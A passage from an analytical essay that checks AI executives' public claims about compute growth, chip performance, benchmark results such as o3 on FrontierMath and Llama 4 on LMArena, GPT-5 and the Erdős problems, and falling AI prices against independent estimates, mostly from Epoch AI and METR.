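Musk's claim from April 2024 has a similar weakness, but it relies on a short period rather than a single model. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly 6× in 2023, by Epoch AI's figures, and someone in the middle of that boom could easily have expected it to continue. But 6× a year is tenfold every 15 months, which falls short of even the slowest rate Musk suggested, tenfold every nine months. Since 2024 the growth has been 2.5× a year, or tenfold every 30 months.

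If new capacity had grown tenfold a year from April 2024 to October 2026, it would have multiplied by about 320, and at tenfold every nine months, by about 2,150. It actually grew 2.5× a year, which multiplied it by about 10 over the same period.

The claim is still wrong under other readings of "coming online." The world's total stock of AI computing power roughly tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing power in a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3× a year. OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in 2024 and again in 2025. Musk's own company might have grown faster for a while, since it was only about to open its first very large data center, but he was talking about AI hardware in general.

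Spending also provides a check that does not require counting chips. Performance per dollar has improved 1.49× a year since 2023, so for capacity to grow tenfold a year, spending on chips would have to grow 6.7× a year. The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year (1.7×), which is very fast for companies of their size but far below the rate required.

### A chip or a data center?

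At London Tech Week in June 2025, Jensen Huang said that AI had advanced a million times in ten years. According to Tom's Hardware's *'In the last 10 years, AI has advanced 1 million times'*, he did not say whether he meant software or hardware, though hardware seems more likely because he runs a chip company.

If he meant the largest training runs, he was right and may have understated the growth. Growth of 4.1× a year for ten years comes to 1.3 million-fold. Comparing individual models gives a similar figure. AlphaGo Fan, the DeepMind program that beat a professional Go player in October 2015, used about 3.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and Grok 4 used 1.3 million times as much. Grok 4 used about 20 million times as much as the largest model in the same data from the first half of 2015.

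If he meant chips, he was wrong by a factor of several thousand. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues at MIT (2026) fitted an exponential curve to the peak speeds of 102 data center chips that Nvidia released up to 2025. GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips that do most AI work. The researchers found that performance on 16-bit numbers doubled every 1.43 years, which is about a 130-fold increase in a decade. When they counted only the fastest chip of each year, it doubled every 1.32 years, or about a 190-fold increase in a decade.

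Most of the remaining growth came from using more chips. Suleyman's essay has the numbers for a rough estimate. State-of-the-art models such as Google's Inception-V3 used about 50 GPUs in 2015, and by mid-2025 xAI was running a supercomputer with 200,000. It had 4,000 times as many chips, each perhaps 130 times as fast, so the whole machine was about half a million times as powerful. Training runs also became longer, which would bring the total increase in training computation to more than a millionfold.

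Chip designers can take credit for the 130-fold improvement in chips, but the 4,000-fold increase in the number of chips came mainly from customers spending more money. Customers can't repeat that increase as easily as engineers can improve a design, since another 4,000-fold increase from 200,000 chips would take 800 million. A listener who believes that chips themselves improved a million-fold will also wrongly expect the price of computing to have collapsed. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that launch prices of the fastest chips rose about 23% a year, so a buyer got only about 24 times as much peak performance per dollar after ten years.

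Suleyman makes a similar mistake when he compares AI hardware with Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He reports that in 2020 eight Nvidia V100 chips took 167 minutes to train BERT, a language model that Google introduced in 2018. By 2023 eight H100s took 5.5 minutes, about 30 times as fast, and 256 H100s took under 20 seconds, 16.5 times as fast as the eight H100s. Suleyman compares both speedups with the roughly threefold improvement that Moore's Law would predict over three years.

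The second speed-up has little to do with better chips. It took 32 times as many chips to finish 16.5 times as fast, so each chip did about half as much work in the same time. The first comparison is fairer because the number of chips stays the same, but the V100 was already three years old in 2020. Nvidia introduced its design in 2017 and the H100's in 2022, so the comparison covers five years of chip development. Peak speed rose about eightfold in that time, and the rest of the 30-fold gain must have come from other things, such as faster memory and better software. These improvements benefit people training models, but they don't show that chips improve ten times as fast as Moore's Law.

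Suleyman's simpler chip figures hold up well. He gives 312 trillion FLOP per second for the A100 of 2020, 989 trillion for the H100 of 2022 and 2,250 trillion for the B200 of 2024. That is a 7.2-fold increase in four years. It means performance doubled every 1.4 years, almost exactly the rate the MIT researchers found over a much longer period.

### Smaller numbers, faster chips

Huang's name is also attached to "Huang's law", the informal rule that the performance of AI chips improves much faster than Moore's Law predicts. Del Sozzo and colleagues agree that Nvidia's chips have outpaced Moore's Law. But they argue that Huang's law gives a rate of progress nearly twice the real one, because it covers only a few recent generations of chips and mixes number formats.

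A computer stores each number in a fixed quantity of binary digits, or bits. A 16-bit format can represent about 65,000 different values, while a 4-bit format can represent only 16. Arithmetic on shorter numbers needs less circuitry and memory, so halving the number of bits usually doubles the operations per second. If a company compares an old chip's 16-bit speed with a new chip's 4-bit speed, the change in format alone therefore accounts for about a fourfold increase.

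The Tom's Hardware article on Huang's speech overstates the improvement in Nvidia's chips by a factor of roughly 19. Nvidia's B200 reaches about 20,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers, and the P100 from 2016 reached 19 trillion on 16-bit numbers. The article calls this a 20,000-fold improvement, but 20,000 divided by 19 is about 1,050. On 16-bit numbers, the improvement is about 120-fold, using Suleyman's figure of 2,250 trillion for the B200. The switch to 4-bit numbers accounts for a factor of 4 in the difference between 120 and 1,050. The remaining factor of about 2 probably comes from a feature that lets recent Nvidia chips skip some multiplications by zero.

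Suleyman also changes number formats without telling the reader. In his essay, he imagines everyone on Earth doing one calculation per second and writes that they would need about 22 days to match one second's work by a single GB300 chip. For 8.2 billion people, that implies a chip speed of about 16,000 trillion calculations per second. This is close to the 4-bit speed of Nvidia's latest Blackwell chips, but about seven times the 16-bit speed he gives for the B200 a few sentences earlier. Matching one second of the B200's work at that 16-bit speed would take about three days. He describes each calculation as a "long digit multiplication", but 4-bit numbers have only 16 possible values.

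Lower precision is a real gain for people who pay to run models. Suleyman is right that developers can use 8-bit or even 4-bit numbers without losing much accuracy, and these users care about the speed and quality of the answers, not the number of bits. But little room remains for further reductions. Going from 16 bits to 4 takes two halvings, and two more would leave a single bit, so a growth rate that includes such steps is not a sound basis for projecting another decade of growth.

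The MIT estimate partly shares the problem. Nvidia's data center chips had no hardware for 16-bit arithmetic before 2016, so the researchers used 32-bit speeds for those years, and their trend includes one drop in precision, from 32-bit to 16-bit. That drop and the tensor cores, specialised circuits for AI arithmetic that Nvidia added in 2017, together raised performance roughly tenfold. Measured with 32-bit arithmetic throughout, performance doubled every 1.67 years, or about 63-fold in a decade.

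These are all peak speeds, and chips can't always get data from memory quickly enough to reach them. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which data can move between a chip and its memory, doubled only about every 3.3 to 3.4 years, so it grew about eightfold in a decade. Suleyman acknowledges this and puts recent growth at about 8× for processing power and 4× for bandwidth. For tasks limited by memory bandwidth, even the 130-fold figure overstates the improvement.

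### A thousand times larger by 2026

In September 2023 Suleyman was running the start-up Inflection AI. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, he said companies would train models "1,000x larger than they currently are in the next three years." He added that Inflection alone would train models 100 times larger than that year's frontier models within 18 months.

To grade this, we have to know what "currently" meant. Later in the interview, the host, Rob Wiblin, described the plan as a training run up to 100 times larger than the one that produced GPT-4, and Suleyman answered without correcting him. GPT-4 was also the natural benchmark for the frontier at the time, since it was the first model above 10²⁵ FLOP, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. "Larger" probably refers to compute rather than parameters, because Suleyman tied his prediction to "the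 compute that we have" and Wiblin was asking about training runs.

Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a training run 1,000 times larger would need 2 × 10²⁸. In September 2026, the largest training run that Epoch AI knew of was still Grok 4's. It used 25 times as much computing power as GPT-4's, a fortieth of what Suleyman predicted. The estimate for GPT-4 is uncertain, but even if GPT-4 had used only a tenth as much, Grok 4's training run would be just 250 times larger.

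A company could have done a bigger run in secret, but probably not one of 2 × 10²⁸ operations. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, the largest data center known in November 2026, has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s. It would need 13 months to perform that many operations at 40% utilisation, though using 8-bit numbers might halve the time. But at the end of 2025, Colossus 2 and its older neighbor together had only about 550,000 H100-equivalents, so no one could have used the full site for long enough.

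The forecast for Inflection was even further off. A run 100 times larger than GPT-4's would need 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or about 320,000 H100s running for six months at 40% utilisation. Inflection had set a speed record in 2023 with 3,500 GPUs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, a far larger company, had 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 for all its research, training and customers. It is unclear how Suleyman reached his figure. He may have been counting something besides raw operations, such as the gain from better algorithms, but he didn't say so.

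Suleyman was more cautious about spending. In the same interview he said that a $10 billion training run was at least five years away and that people's arithmetic on the subject was often wrong. This is hard to reconcile with his forecast of runs using 2 × 10²⁸ operations within three years. A run of that size would take about 14 billion hours on an H100 at 40% utilisation, which would cost $28 billion at $2 an hour. Suleyman expected the next generation of chips to deliver two to three times as much computing per dollar, which would reduce the cost to between $9 billion and $14 billion. His spending forecast looks much more accurate so far. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on all of its computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

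Suleyman wasn't wrong about how quickly companies would acquire hardware. OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. But by 2025 about half of it was serving users, and much of the rest probably went to experiments. The largest training runs had also become less attractive. GPT-4.5, an unusually large model that OpenAI released in February 2025, disappointed many people. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You of Epoch AI, who believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. A company that can get a better product by using its chips elsewhere has little reason to train a model 1,000 times larger, even if it could.

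### A thousandfold by the end of 2028

Suleyman's newer forecast is worded much like the old one, but it is about effective compute, which makes it far easier to reach if the term includes better algorithms. From the essay's publication on 8 April 2026 to the end of 2028 is 2.73 years. If training compute keeps growing 5× a year, it will rise by a factor of 5^2.73, or 81. If the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, as Suleyman writes, algorithms will contribute a further factor of 2^(2.73 × 12/8), or 17. The product is about 1,400×, somewhat more than his forecast requires. Growth of 4.4× a year in training compute would be enough, which is within Epoch AI's range of 4× to 6×.

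If training compute grew only as fast as chip sales, at 2.5× a year, it would rise 12-fold, and effective compute would rise about 200-fold.

The contribution from algorithms is even less certain than that from hardware. Epoch AI estimates it at 3× a year, with a range from 2× to 6×. Halving every eight months is 2.8× a year, close to Epoch AI's estimate. The table shows how much the result depends on both assumptions.

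| Growth in training compute | Algorithms improve 2× a year | Algorithms improve 2.8× a year (Suleyman's figure) | Algorithms improve 6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5× a year | 80× | 200× | 1,600× |
| 5× a year | 540× | 1,400× | 10,800× |

A thousandfold increase is well within these limits, so the forecast is reasonable. It will also be hard to check, because researchers who disagree about algorithms could look at the same models in 2028 and reach estimates that differ by more than a factor of ten.

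Under Suleyman's own definition of effective compute, which excludes better algorithms, his forecast is far too high. Effective compute would grow 81-fold at the current trend, and no trend in the independent data comes near the 12.5× a year his forecast requires.

The hardware for the easier version may well exist. Beyond the contribution from algorithms, the forecast requires about 59 times as much training compute, or a run of about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP if Grok 4 is the starting point. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion data center to have computing capacity equal to 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. At 40% utilisation, the site could finish that run in under eight months. Meta would have to give the whole site to one model, though, and experience since 2023 suggests companies may prefer not to.

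There is also some doubt about whether the 5× trend still holds. Epoch AI fitted it to models since 2020 but has had little data on closed frontier models since early 2025. In 2025 it projected that around 30 models would pass 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027. Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 models used less than that counts slightly against the projection but doesn't refute it.

### What could slow the growth

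Part of the growth in training compute has come from running the chips for longer. Epoch AI finds that training time for frontier language models has increased about 1.4× a year since 2020. This can't go on indefinitely, because a company that begins a very long run today could be overtaken by one that waits for better chips and algorithms. Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months aren't worthwhile, and that frontier models will reach this limit in May 2027, with a range from August 2025 to September 2029.

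If training runs stopped getting longer and nothing made up for it, growth would fall from 5× a year to about 3.6× (5/1.4). Applied from May 2027, that would reduce Suleyman's thousandfold increase to about 800-fold, which is still close to his figure. Epoch AI also attributes about a third of all growth since 2018 to longer runs, a larger share than the 1.4× implies. Without that third, growth would be about 2.9× a year. Companies could make up the difference by using more chips at once or by spreading a run across several data centers.

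The leading companies' share of the world's chips sets another limit. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15% to 20% of all working AI computing power at the end of 2025. The five developers with the most computing power, which also include xAI and the AI divisions of Google and Meta, probably used less than half. The rest served other AI companies, cloud customers and systems such as those that choose Instagram posts. As long as other users hold so much of the supply, the leaders can grow faster than the industry by taking a larger share.

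Epoch AI gives an example in which the top two companies have 20% of the world's computing power and quadruple their own each year while the world's total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year, doubling in about two and a half years and passing 80% within five. After that, they can grow only as fast as chip production.

This ceiling probably won't determine whether Suleyman's forecast for 2028 comes true. The same growth would raise OpenAI and Anthropic's share from 15–20% at the end of 2025 to 36–47% at the end of 2028, which would still leave them room to grow. Recent spending also fits the faster trend. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing 4× a year and OpenAI's 3×. Each dollar buys about 1.5 times as much performance every year, so their computing power could be growing about 6× and 4.5× a year. The 200-fold result is therefore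 more useful as a warning about the years after 2028 than as a forecast for 2028.

In those later years, money becomes the main difficulty. Worldwide capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world GDP. Once the leading companies had used up their room to grow, sustaining 4× annual growth would require spending to more than double each year, even with cheaper chips. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI sped up economic growth dramatically. Without that, it does not expect progress to stop abruptly, because the stock of chips would keep growing for years on a constant budget and researchers could keep finding better methods.

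Another forecast in Suleyman's essay has the same problem. He calls it plausible that by 2030 the world will add 200 gigawatts of AI computing every year, about the combined peak power use of the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Italy. Epoch AI estimates that the data center Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, draws about 1.1 gigawatts and cost about $35 billion. At that price, 200 gigawatts would cost about $6.4 trillion a year, more than six times the total for 2026. Spending would reach that level in 2030 if it grew about 60% a year, slightly less than the big cloud companies' recent rate. Suleyman names energy as the constraint and points to the falling cost of solar panels and batteries, but he doesn't discuss who would pay for the chips.

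## Are the claims about what models can do right when they are made?

Computing power matters only if it makes models better, and executives make confident claims about that too. Outsiders can check many of these claims, because anyone can test a model once it is on sale. Checking is harder when a company describes a model before releasing it, or talks about "performance" without saying how it measured it.

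### "There is no wall"

In the autumn of 2024, several news reports said that larger models were no longer bringing the expected gains. OpenAI had trained its next model, code-named Orion, partly on text written by other models. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* reports that anonymous employees said this made Orion too much like its predecessors. On 14 November, Altman posted "there is no wall." According to TIME, he was responding to a post on X in which Marcus said he had been right to predict diminishing returns. O'Toole (2024), in *AI Quotation of the Year*, takes Altman's post to mean that nothing was blocking AI's advance toward superhuman ability.

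Amodei was more careful. He said, "We don't see any evidence that things are leveling off," but added that progress could stop at any time and that he wondered about this with every new model.

The people who saw a slowdown had some evidence. The record score on Epoch AI's capabilities index (ECI) rose only 2.6 points in 14 months, from 126.2 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 128.8 for GPT-4o in May 2024. But the slow period had ended by the time Altman posted, because OpenAI's first reasoning models had raised the record to 136.6 that September. The record was 150.3 a year after his post and 174 two years after it, with Claude Fable 5.2.

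Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether this change of pace was real. The researchers took four measures of progress, fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data for each, from a straight line to one that rises to infinity, and checked how well each curve predicted later results. Progress had clearly sped up on three of the measures (the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests). Two separate straight lines described it best, one for reasoning models and one for the others, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast.

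The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML is a set of unusual machine learning problems in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it might have missed an acceleration. But the three measures that showed acceleration mostly test programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies can therefore train models by rewarding correct ones. Progress in other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

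Altman's claim that "there is no wall" was correct as a prediction that models would keep improving. If anything, it was too modest, because the pace of improvement was about to more than double. Altman also knew things his critics didn't, since OpenAI announced its next reasoning model, o3, five weeks later.

The reports about Orion were mostly right as well. OpenAI released it as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and it scored 137.6 on the ECI, a record for a model without reasoning but 5 points below o1, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described the situation best in a passage quoted in Willison (2024). He wrote that the wall was real "in a very narrow sense", because larger models were gaining less on hard benchmarks than earlier ones had. He considered it false in a larger sense, because companies could now also get better results by using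 more computing power on each answer.

Altman's four words could carry either of these two senses and include no quantity or date, so they can't be scored, although the optimistic view they expressed did well. Amodei's statement can't be scored either, because it describes what his company had seen in private.

Independent researchers have also been too cautious. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, guessed in January 2026 that the longest 50% time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, written in March, she called her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative. The record had risen from about 5 hours to about 12 between models released two and a half months apart. Measurements at that length were already imprecise (the 95% range for the newer model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours), but METR's November update, with its tasks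 of about a working week, suggests she was right to revise upward.

### Nadella's six months

Nadella (2024) did give a number in *Ignite Keynote*, a speech in Chicago five days after Altman's post. He said that Moore's Law had doubled performance every 18 months and that with AI "we've now started to see that doubling every six months or so." He added that such laws were only empirical observations and that it was good for people to be skeptical of them.

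He didn't say what was doubling, and his wording changed between occasions. The previous month, Nadella (2024), in *Berlin Germany AI Tour Keynote*, had followed the same claim with a remark about "performance per dollar per watt", a measure of efficiency. In January 2025, Nadella (2025), in *Bangalore AI Tour Keynote*, said "capacity" was doubling. In April 2025 it was "model performance", in a post reproduced in Laptop Mag's *Microsoft CEO brags, AI model performance is "doubling every 6 months"* (2025). The headline of Computer Weekly's *Microsoft Ignite* presented the Chicago speech as a claim about "AI capabilities".

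The table compares his six months with independent estimates for several things he might have meant.

| What might be doubling | Independent estimate of the doubling time |
|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5.2 months |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 9 months |
| Peak speed of Nvidia's data center chips | 17 months |
| AI chip performance per dollar | 20 months |
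| Length of task a model can complete, since 2019 | 7 months |
| Length of task a model can complete, since 2023 | 4.3 months |
| Score on the ECI | none, because it rises by a fixed number of points a year |

Nadella's six-month doubling time is a good figure for training compute and falls between METR's two estimates for task length, but it is about three times too fast for chips. He may have meant effective compute, which would fit the causes he listed in April 2025 (pre-training, inference-time compute and system design). If so, his figure was too slow, because compute growing 5× a year and algorithms improving 3× a year multiply to 15×, a doubling about every three months.

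But nobody has shown that models become twice as *capable* every six months, because nobody has a unit of capability that can double. METR's measure, the length of the tasks models can complete, comes closest, but doubling a task's length doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty, as Fithian found for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes. At METR's long-run rate, the leading models were in that range in 2023 and 2024, just before Nadella began making the claim, so some of those doublings probably required smaller gains in capability than others.

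A listener could reasonably conclude that the inputs to AI were growing about fourfold a year. The headline's version of the claim is too vague to be right or wrong.

### OpenAI's o3 and FrontierMath

Launch-day benchmark scores are much more precise. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced o3 and said the model had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics test OpenAI had funded. No other model had scored above about 2%. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said on a livestream that the company had seen this result internally, using "aggressive test-time compute settings".

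Test-time compute is the computing power a model uses while answering. A company can let a model reason for longer, or run it many times on one problem and combine the answers. Both usually raise the model's score and the cost of running it.

At that point, nobody outside OpenAI had tested o3. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed OpenAI had reported the result accurately. But The Decoder quotes him as saying that Epoch AI couldn't vouch for the result until it had tested o3 on problems it was still developing and would withhold from OpenAI.

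OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3*, Epoch AI published its own results on 18 April, in which o3 solved only about 10% of the problems.

BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*, a copy of a TechCrunch article, gives Epoch AI's possible explanations for the lower score. OpenAI might have used more test-time compute or a better scaffold, which is the software that gives a model tools and manages its attempts. OpenAI might also have used the 180 problems in the November 2024 version of FrontierMath, whereas Epoch AI used 290 problems from the February 2025 version.

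The new questions can't account for the whole drop. A score of 25% on 180 problems is 45 correct answers. If the larger set included all 180 of those problems and the December model failed all 110 new ones, it would still have scored 45 out of 290, or 15.5%. So either the model had changed or it was run with less computing power.

OpenAI sold customers a different version of o3 from the one it had demonstrated in December, under the same name. According to Candid.Technology, Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had optimized the released version to be cheaper, faster and more useful in general, and that its results might differ from those of the December version.

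The figures OpenAI published in December included a lower-bound score that matched what Epoch AI later found, but viewers of the livestream heard the higher score. A fair announcement would have said that o3 solved about 10% of the problems under ordinary conditions and over 25% with far more computing power, and that the version on sale might do worse.

The claim that o3 was a large advance was correct. Even 10% was about five times the previous best, and o3 set a record of 147.1 on the ECI when it came out. But a mathematician deciding whether to pay for o3 needed the 10% figure, while the 25% figure was more useful to someone who wanted to know what AI could do regardless of cost.

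### Llama 4 and SWE-bench Verified

A more serious case came that same month, April 2025, when Meta released its Llama 4 models and advertised that one of them, Maverick, ranked second on LMArena. LMArena is a website that ranks models by having people type a question, get answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. But the version of Maverick that people had voted on was an experimental one, tuned for conversation, which developers couldn't download. The downloadable version later ranked 32nd.

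GizmoTechGuru's *Behind the Numbers* (2025) notes that Meta admitted using scores from a different version of its model than the one it released. OpenAI's December score was at least for a model still months from release, but Meta published its LMArena rank on release day, so readers had good reason to think the rank belonged to the model they were getting.

The ECI gives Maverick 133.0 points, about the same as DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released more than three months earlier. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released a week earlier, scores nearly 12 points higher. Maverick was therefore behind the frontier, as its later rank suggested. Votes measure what people like to read, and a company can tune a model for that without making it much better at anything else.

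A score can mislead even when the company has honestly tested the right model. In SWE-bench Verified, a model gets a description of a real bug in open-source software and must change the code so that a set of tests passes. OpenAI helped create this version of the benchmark in 2024, and companies routinely quoted scores on it when they launched programming models. In February 2026, OpenAI said that the benchmark had lost its value because models had seen some of the problems during training and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

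A model scores too high when it remembers a solution and too low when a faulty test rejects its correct solution. The size of these errors differs from model to model, so nobody can simply subtract them. The small differences between rival models that companies liked to point out at launch probably meant very little.

Passing the tests also proved less than many people assumed. Maintainers, who decide which changes go into a project, rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). They objected to poor code and to changes that broke the project's conventions. At that rate, a model that scored 80% would have produced acceptable changes for about 40% of the problems.

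### Ten Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems behind when he died in 1996. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, collects them on a website and marks each one as open or solved.

In October 2025, the mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten Erdős problems "listed as open" and made significant partial progress on eleven more. Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, then posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and that all of them had been open for decades. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* quotes both posts. The ten problems had already been solved, although a website still listed them as open, so Sellke's wording was correct and Weil's was false.

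Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found published papers that already contained the solutions. On his site, "open" only meant that he didn't know of a paper that solved the problem. Weil deleted the post. *OpenAI's 'embarrassing' math* (Ha, 2025) reported that Hassabis called the episode "embarrassing" and that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, mocked it with a pun. Both worked for competitors of OpenAI, but Bloom had no rival product to sell and knew the problems better than they did.

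The mistake was easy to make but also foreseeable. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that 111 problems on the site went from open to solved between the start of 2024 and August 2025, in some cases because someone had found an old proof. In January 2026, a team led by Google DeepMind published a systematic search through 700 of the open problems. The team had solved four and found old, forgotten solutions to nine more, so more than two thirds of the apparent successes were rediscoveries.

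Two young amateurs, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, also mistook a solved problem for an open one. On Christmas morning 2025, Barreto announced what they believed was the first Erdős problem solved entirely by a language model. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it himself in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted the error and asked everyone to search the literature more carefully.

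Ten days later, by 4 January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had produced a real solution to problem 728, which is about when certain numbers divide others. A separate AI tool confirmed the logic of the proof, and nobody could find an earlier solution. The solution came less than three months after Weil's post.

Progress was quick after that. In May, another DeepMind team reported that its system had solved 9 of 353 open problems on its own, for a few hundred dollars each. On 20 May, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a famous 1946 claim about how often the same distance can occur among points on a plane. Most mathematicians had believed the conjecture. The model found a counterexample using tools from algebraic number theory, a distant field that no one had successfully applied to the problem. Timothy Gowers, a leading mathematician, wrote that he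 would have recommended the paper to one of the field's top journals "without any hesitation". In August, OpenAI announced ten more results from an unreleased model called Astra, including solutions to three more Erdős problems.

OpenAI had learned from earlier claims. In May 2026 it published the unit distance result with a companion paper in which nine mathematicians commented on the proof and presented a simpler version, so readers didn't have to rely on the company's word for the result.

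Weil's post was false when he wrote it in October 2025, though AI systems had produced one new solution less than three months later and ten after about seven months, counting DeepMind's two papers together. GPT-5, the model he was describing, had searched the literature well, which is useful to mathematicians but is a different skill from finding new solutions, so anyone who relied on the post at the time would have been wrong about what GPT-5 could do.

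It was reasonable to conclude from the post that Weil had not checked his facts. Some of the people who laughed at it surely also concluded that AI was nowhere near solving open problems, and that proved wrong almost immediately. When capabilities improve this fast, a false claim is weak evidence about what models will be able to do next year. Models' success in 2026 also doesn't show that the claims made in 2025 were honest or careful.

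Altman's August 2025 comparison of GPT-5 to a "PhD-level expert" in any subject was also premature, and "any subject" is still the weakest part of the claim. In METR's tests, GPT-5 failed every attempt at about a third of the software tasks that take people around two hours, which an expert would not do in their own subject. By mid-2026 the description fit mathematics much better, at least in some areas. Erdős's problems are mostly in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, which suit language models well. Bloom told Physics World that he knew of nothing interesting AI had done in category theory, a more abstract field.

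### Falling prices

Some claims about AI are too modest. In his February 2025 essay *Three Observations*, Altman wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about "10x every 12 months".

To check Altman's figure, we need the price of a fixed level of performance, because comparing the newest model with last year's newest would mix up price and quality. In March 2025, Epoch AI tracked the price of the cheapest model that reached each of several performance levels on several benchmarks. Prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the level, with a median of 50. Altman's figure is close to the bottom of that range.

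OpenAI's own prices show a similar decline. In March 2023, GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens. In July 2024, GPT-4o mini cost $0.15 and $0.60. The two models score almost the same on the ECI (126.2 for GPT-4 and 126.9 for GPT-4o mini), so the price of roughly the same ability fell 200-fold for input and 100-fold for output in 16 months, or about 53-fold and 32-fold a year.

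Altman's example was wrong as written, though the general claim it supported was cautious. He wrote that the price per token had dropped about 150-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. The list price actually fell only four- to twelvefold, depending on the version of GPT-4o and on whether one counts input or output tokens. His number fits GPT-4o mini, so he may have left out the word "mini".

Suleyman chose a figure from the high end of the range, writing in April 2026 that the cost of answering PhD-level science questions with some recent models had "collapsed by up to 900x on an annualized basis". The sentence is accurate because of the qualifiers "some" and "up to". But Epoch AI found that the price of GPT-4's level of performance on such questions fell 40-fold a year, which would make prices 1,600 times lower after two years. A reader who remembers only "900x" will expect them to be 810,000 times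 lower.

An annualized figure can describe a change measured over less than a year. A price that falls 30-fold in six months is falling at an annualized rate of 900-fold (30 × 30), even if nobody has seen a 900-fold fall. Very fast declines over short periods rarely last.

Cheaper chips explain little of the fall in token prices. Chip performance per dollar rises only about 1.5× a year, so even with the tenfold annual fall Altman describes, a factor of nearly 7 must come from other sources, such as smaller models that match older large ones, better software or thinner profit margins. Suleyman concludes that the cost of cognitive work is "approaching zero". That may be true of work that last year's models could already do, but most customers want the newest model, and reasoning models write many more tokens per answer, so a task can cost more even as the price per token falls.

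### What a score says about work

By late 2026, few benchmarks were still hard enough to test the best models. In September, the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the revised Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the benchmark's hardest level. When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. Astra also solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning that it can no longer be used to tell strong models apart.

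The 25% score that OpenAI announced for o3 in December 2024, on easier FrontierMath problems, now looks small. FrontierMath problems are very hard, and the improvement is real. But each has a definite answer that a computer can check, and someone has already chosen the question and stated it clearly. A research mathematician also has to decide which problems are worth years of effort.

Programming benchmarks have moved closer to actual work. Cognition, which makes AI coding tools, launched FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026. It grades a code change on whether a project's maintainer would accept it, which SWE-bench did not test. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in the comparison Anthropic published when it launched the model. Anthropic sells the model, so an independent test would be welcome.

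Even taken at face value, 49.1% doesn't mean that AI can do half of a programmer's job, partly because the programmer still has to find out which changes are good. Suppose writing a change takes four hours and reviewing one takes an hour. If half the changes are acceptable, the programmer spends an average of two hours reviewing for each one accepted. The work is then only twice as fast, even though the AI wrote all of the code. If each review took two hours, the AI would save no time.

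METR found that AI agents score substantially lower when people grade their work as a whole than when it is graded by automatic tests. METR also expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across different kinds of valuable work, so a model might manage tasks that take a week in one field but only tasks that take a few minutes in another.

The largest gap so far comes from the companies' own records. Naam extrapolated a time horizon of 26.7 hours, at 80% success, for the best models of September 2026. This was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for real tasks inside the company (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). The comparison is rough, partly because some of the internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone. METR's November tests showed a similar weakness on open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America, companies find it harder to train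 models for work where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm, such as choosing a new direction for research.

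## Does AI write most of the companies' code and speed up their research?

AI companies use their own models to build the next ones, so they see how the technology affects skilled work before anyone else. Outsiders mostly have to rely on what the companies report. The best-known claim of this kind is Amodei's forecast that AI would soon write 90% of code. He and his colleagues have discussed it so often that their statements can be traced from an initial guess to a published measurement.

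### Ninety percent in three to six months

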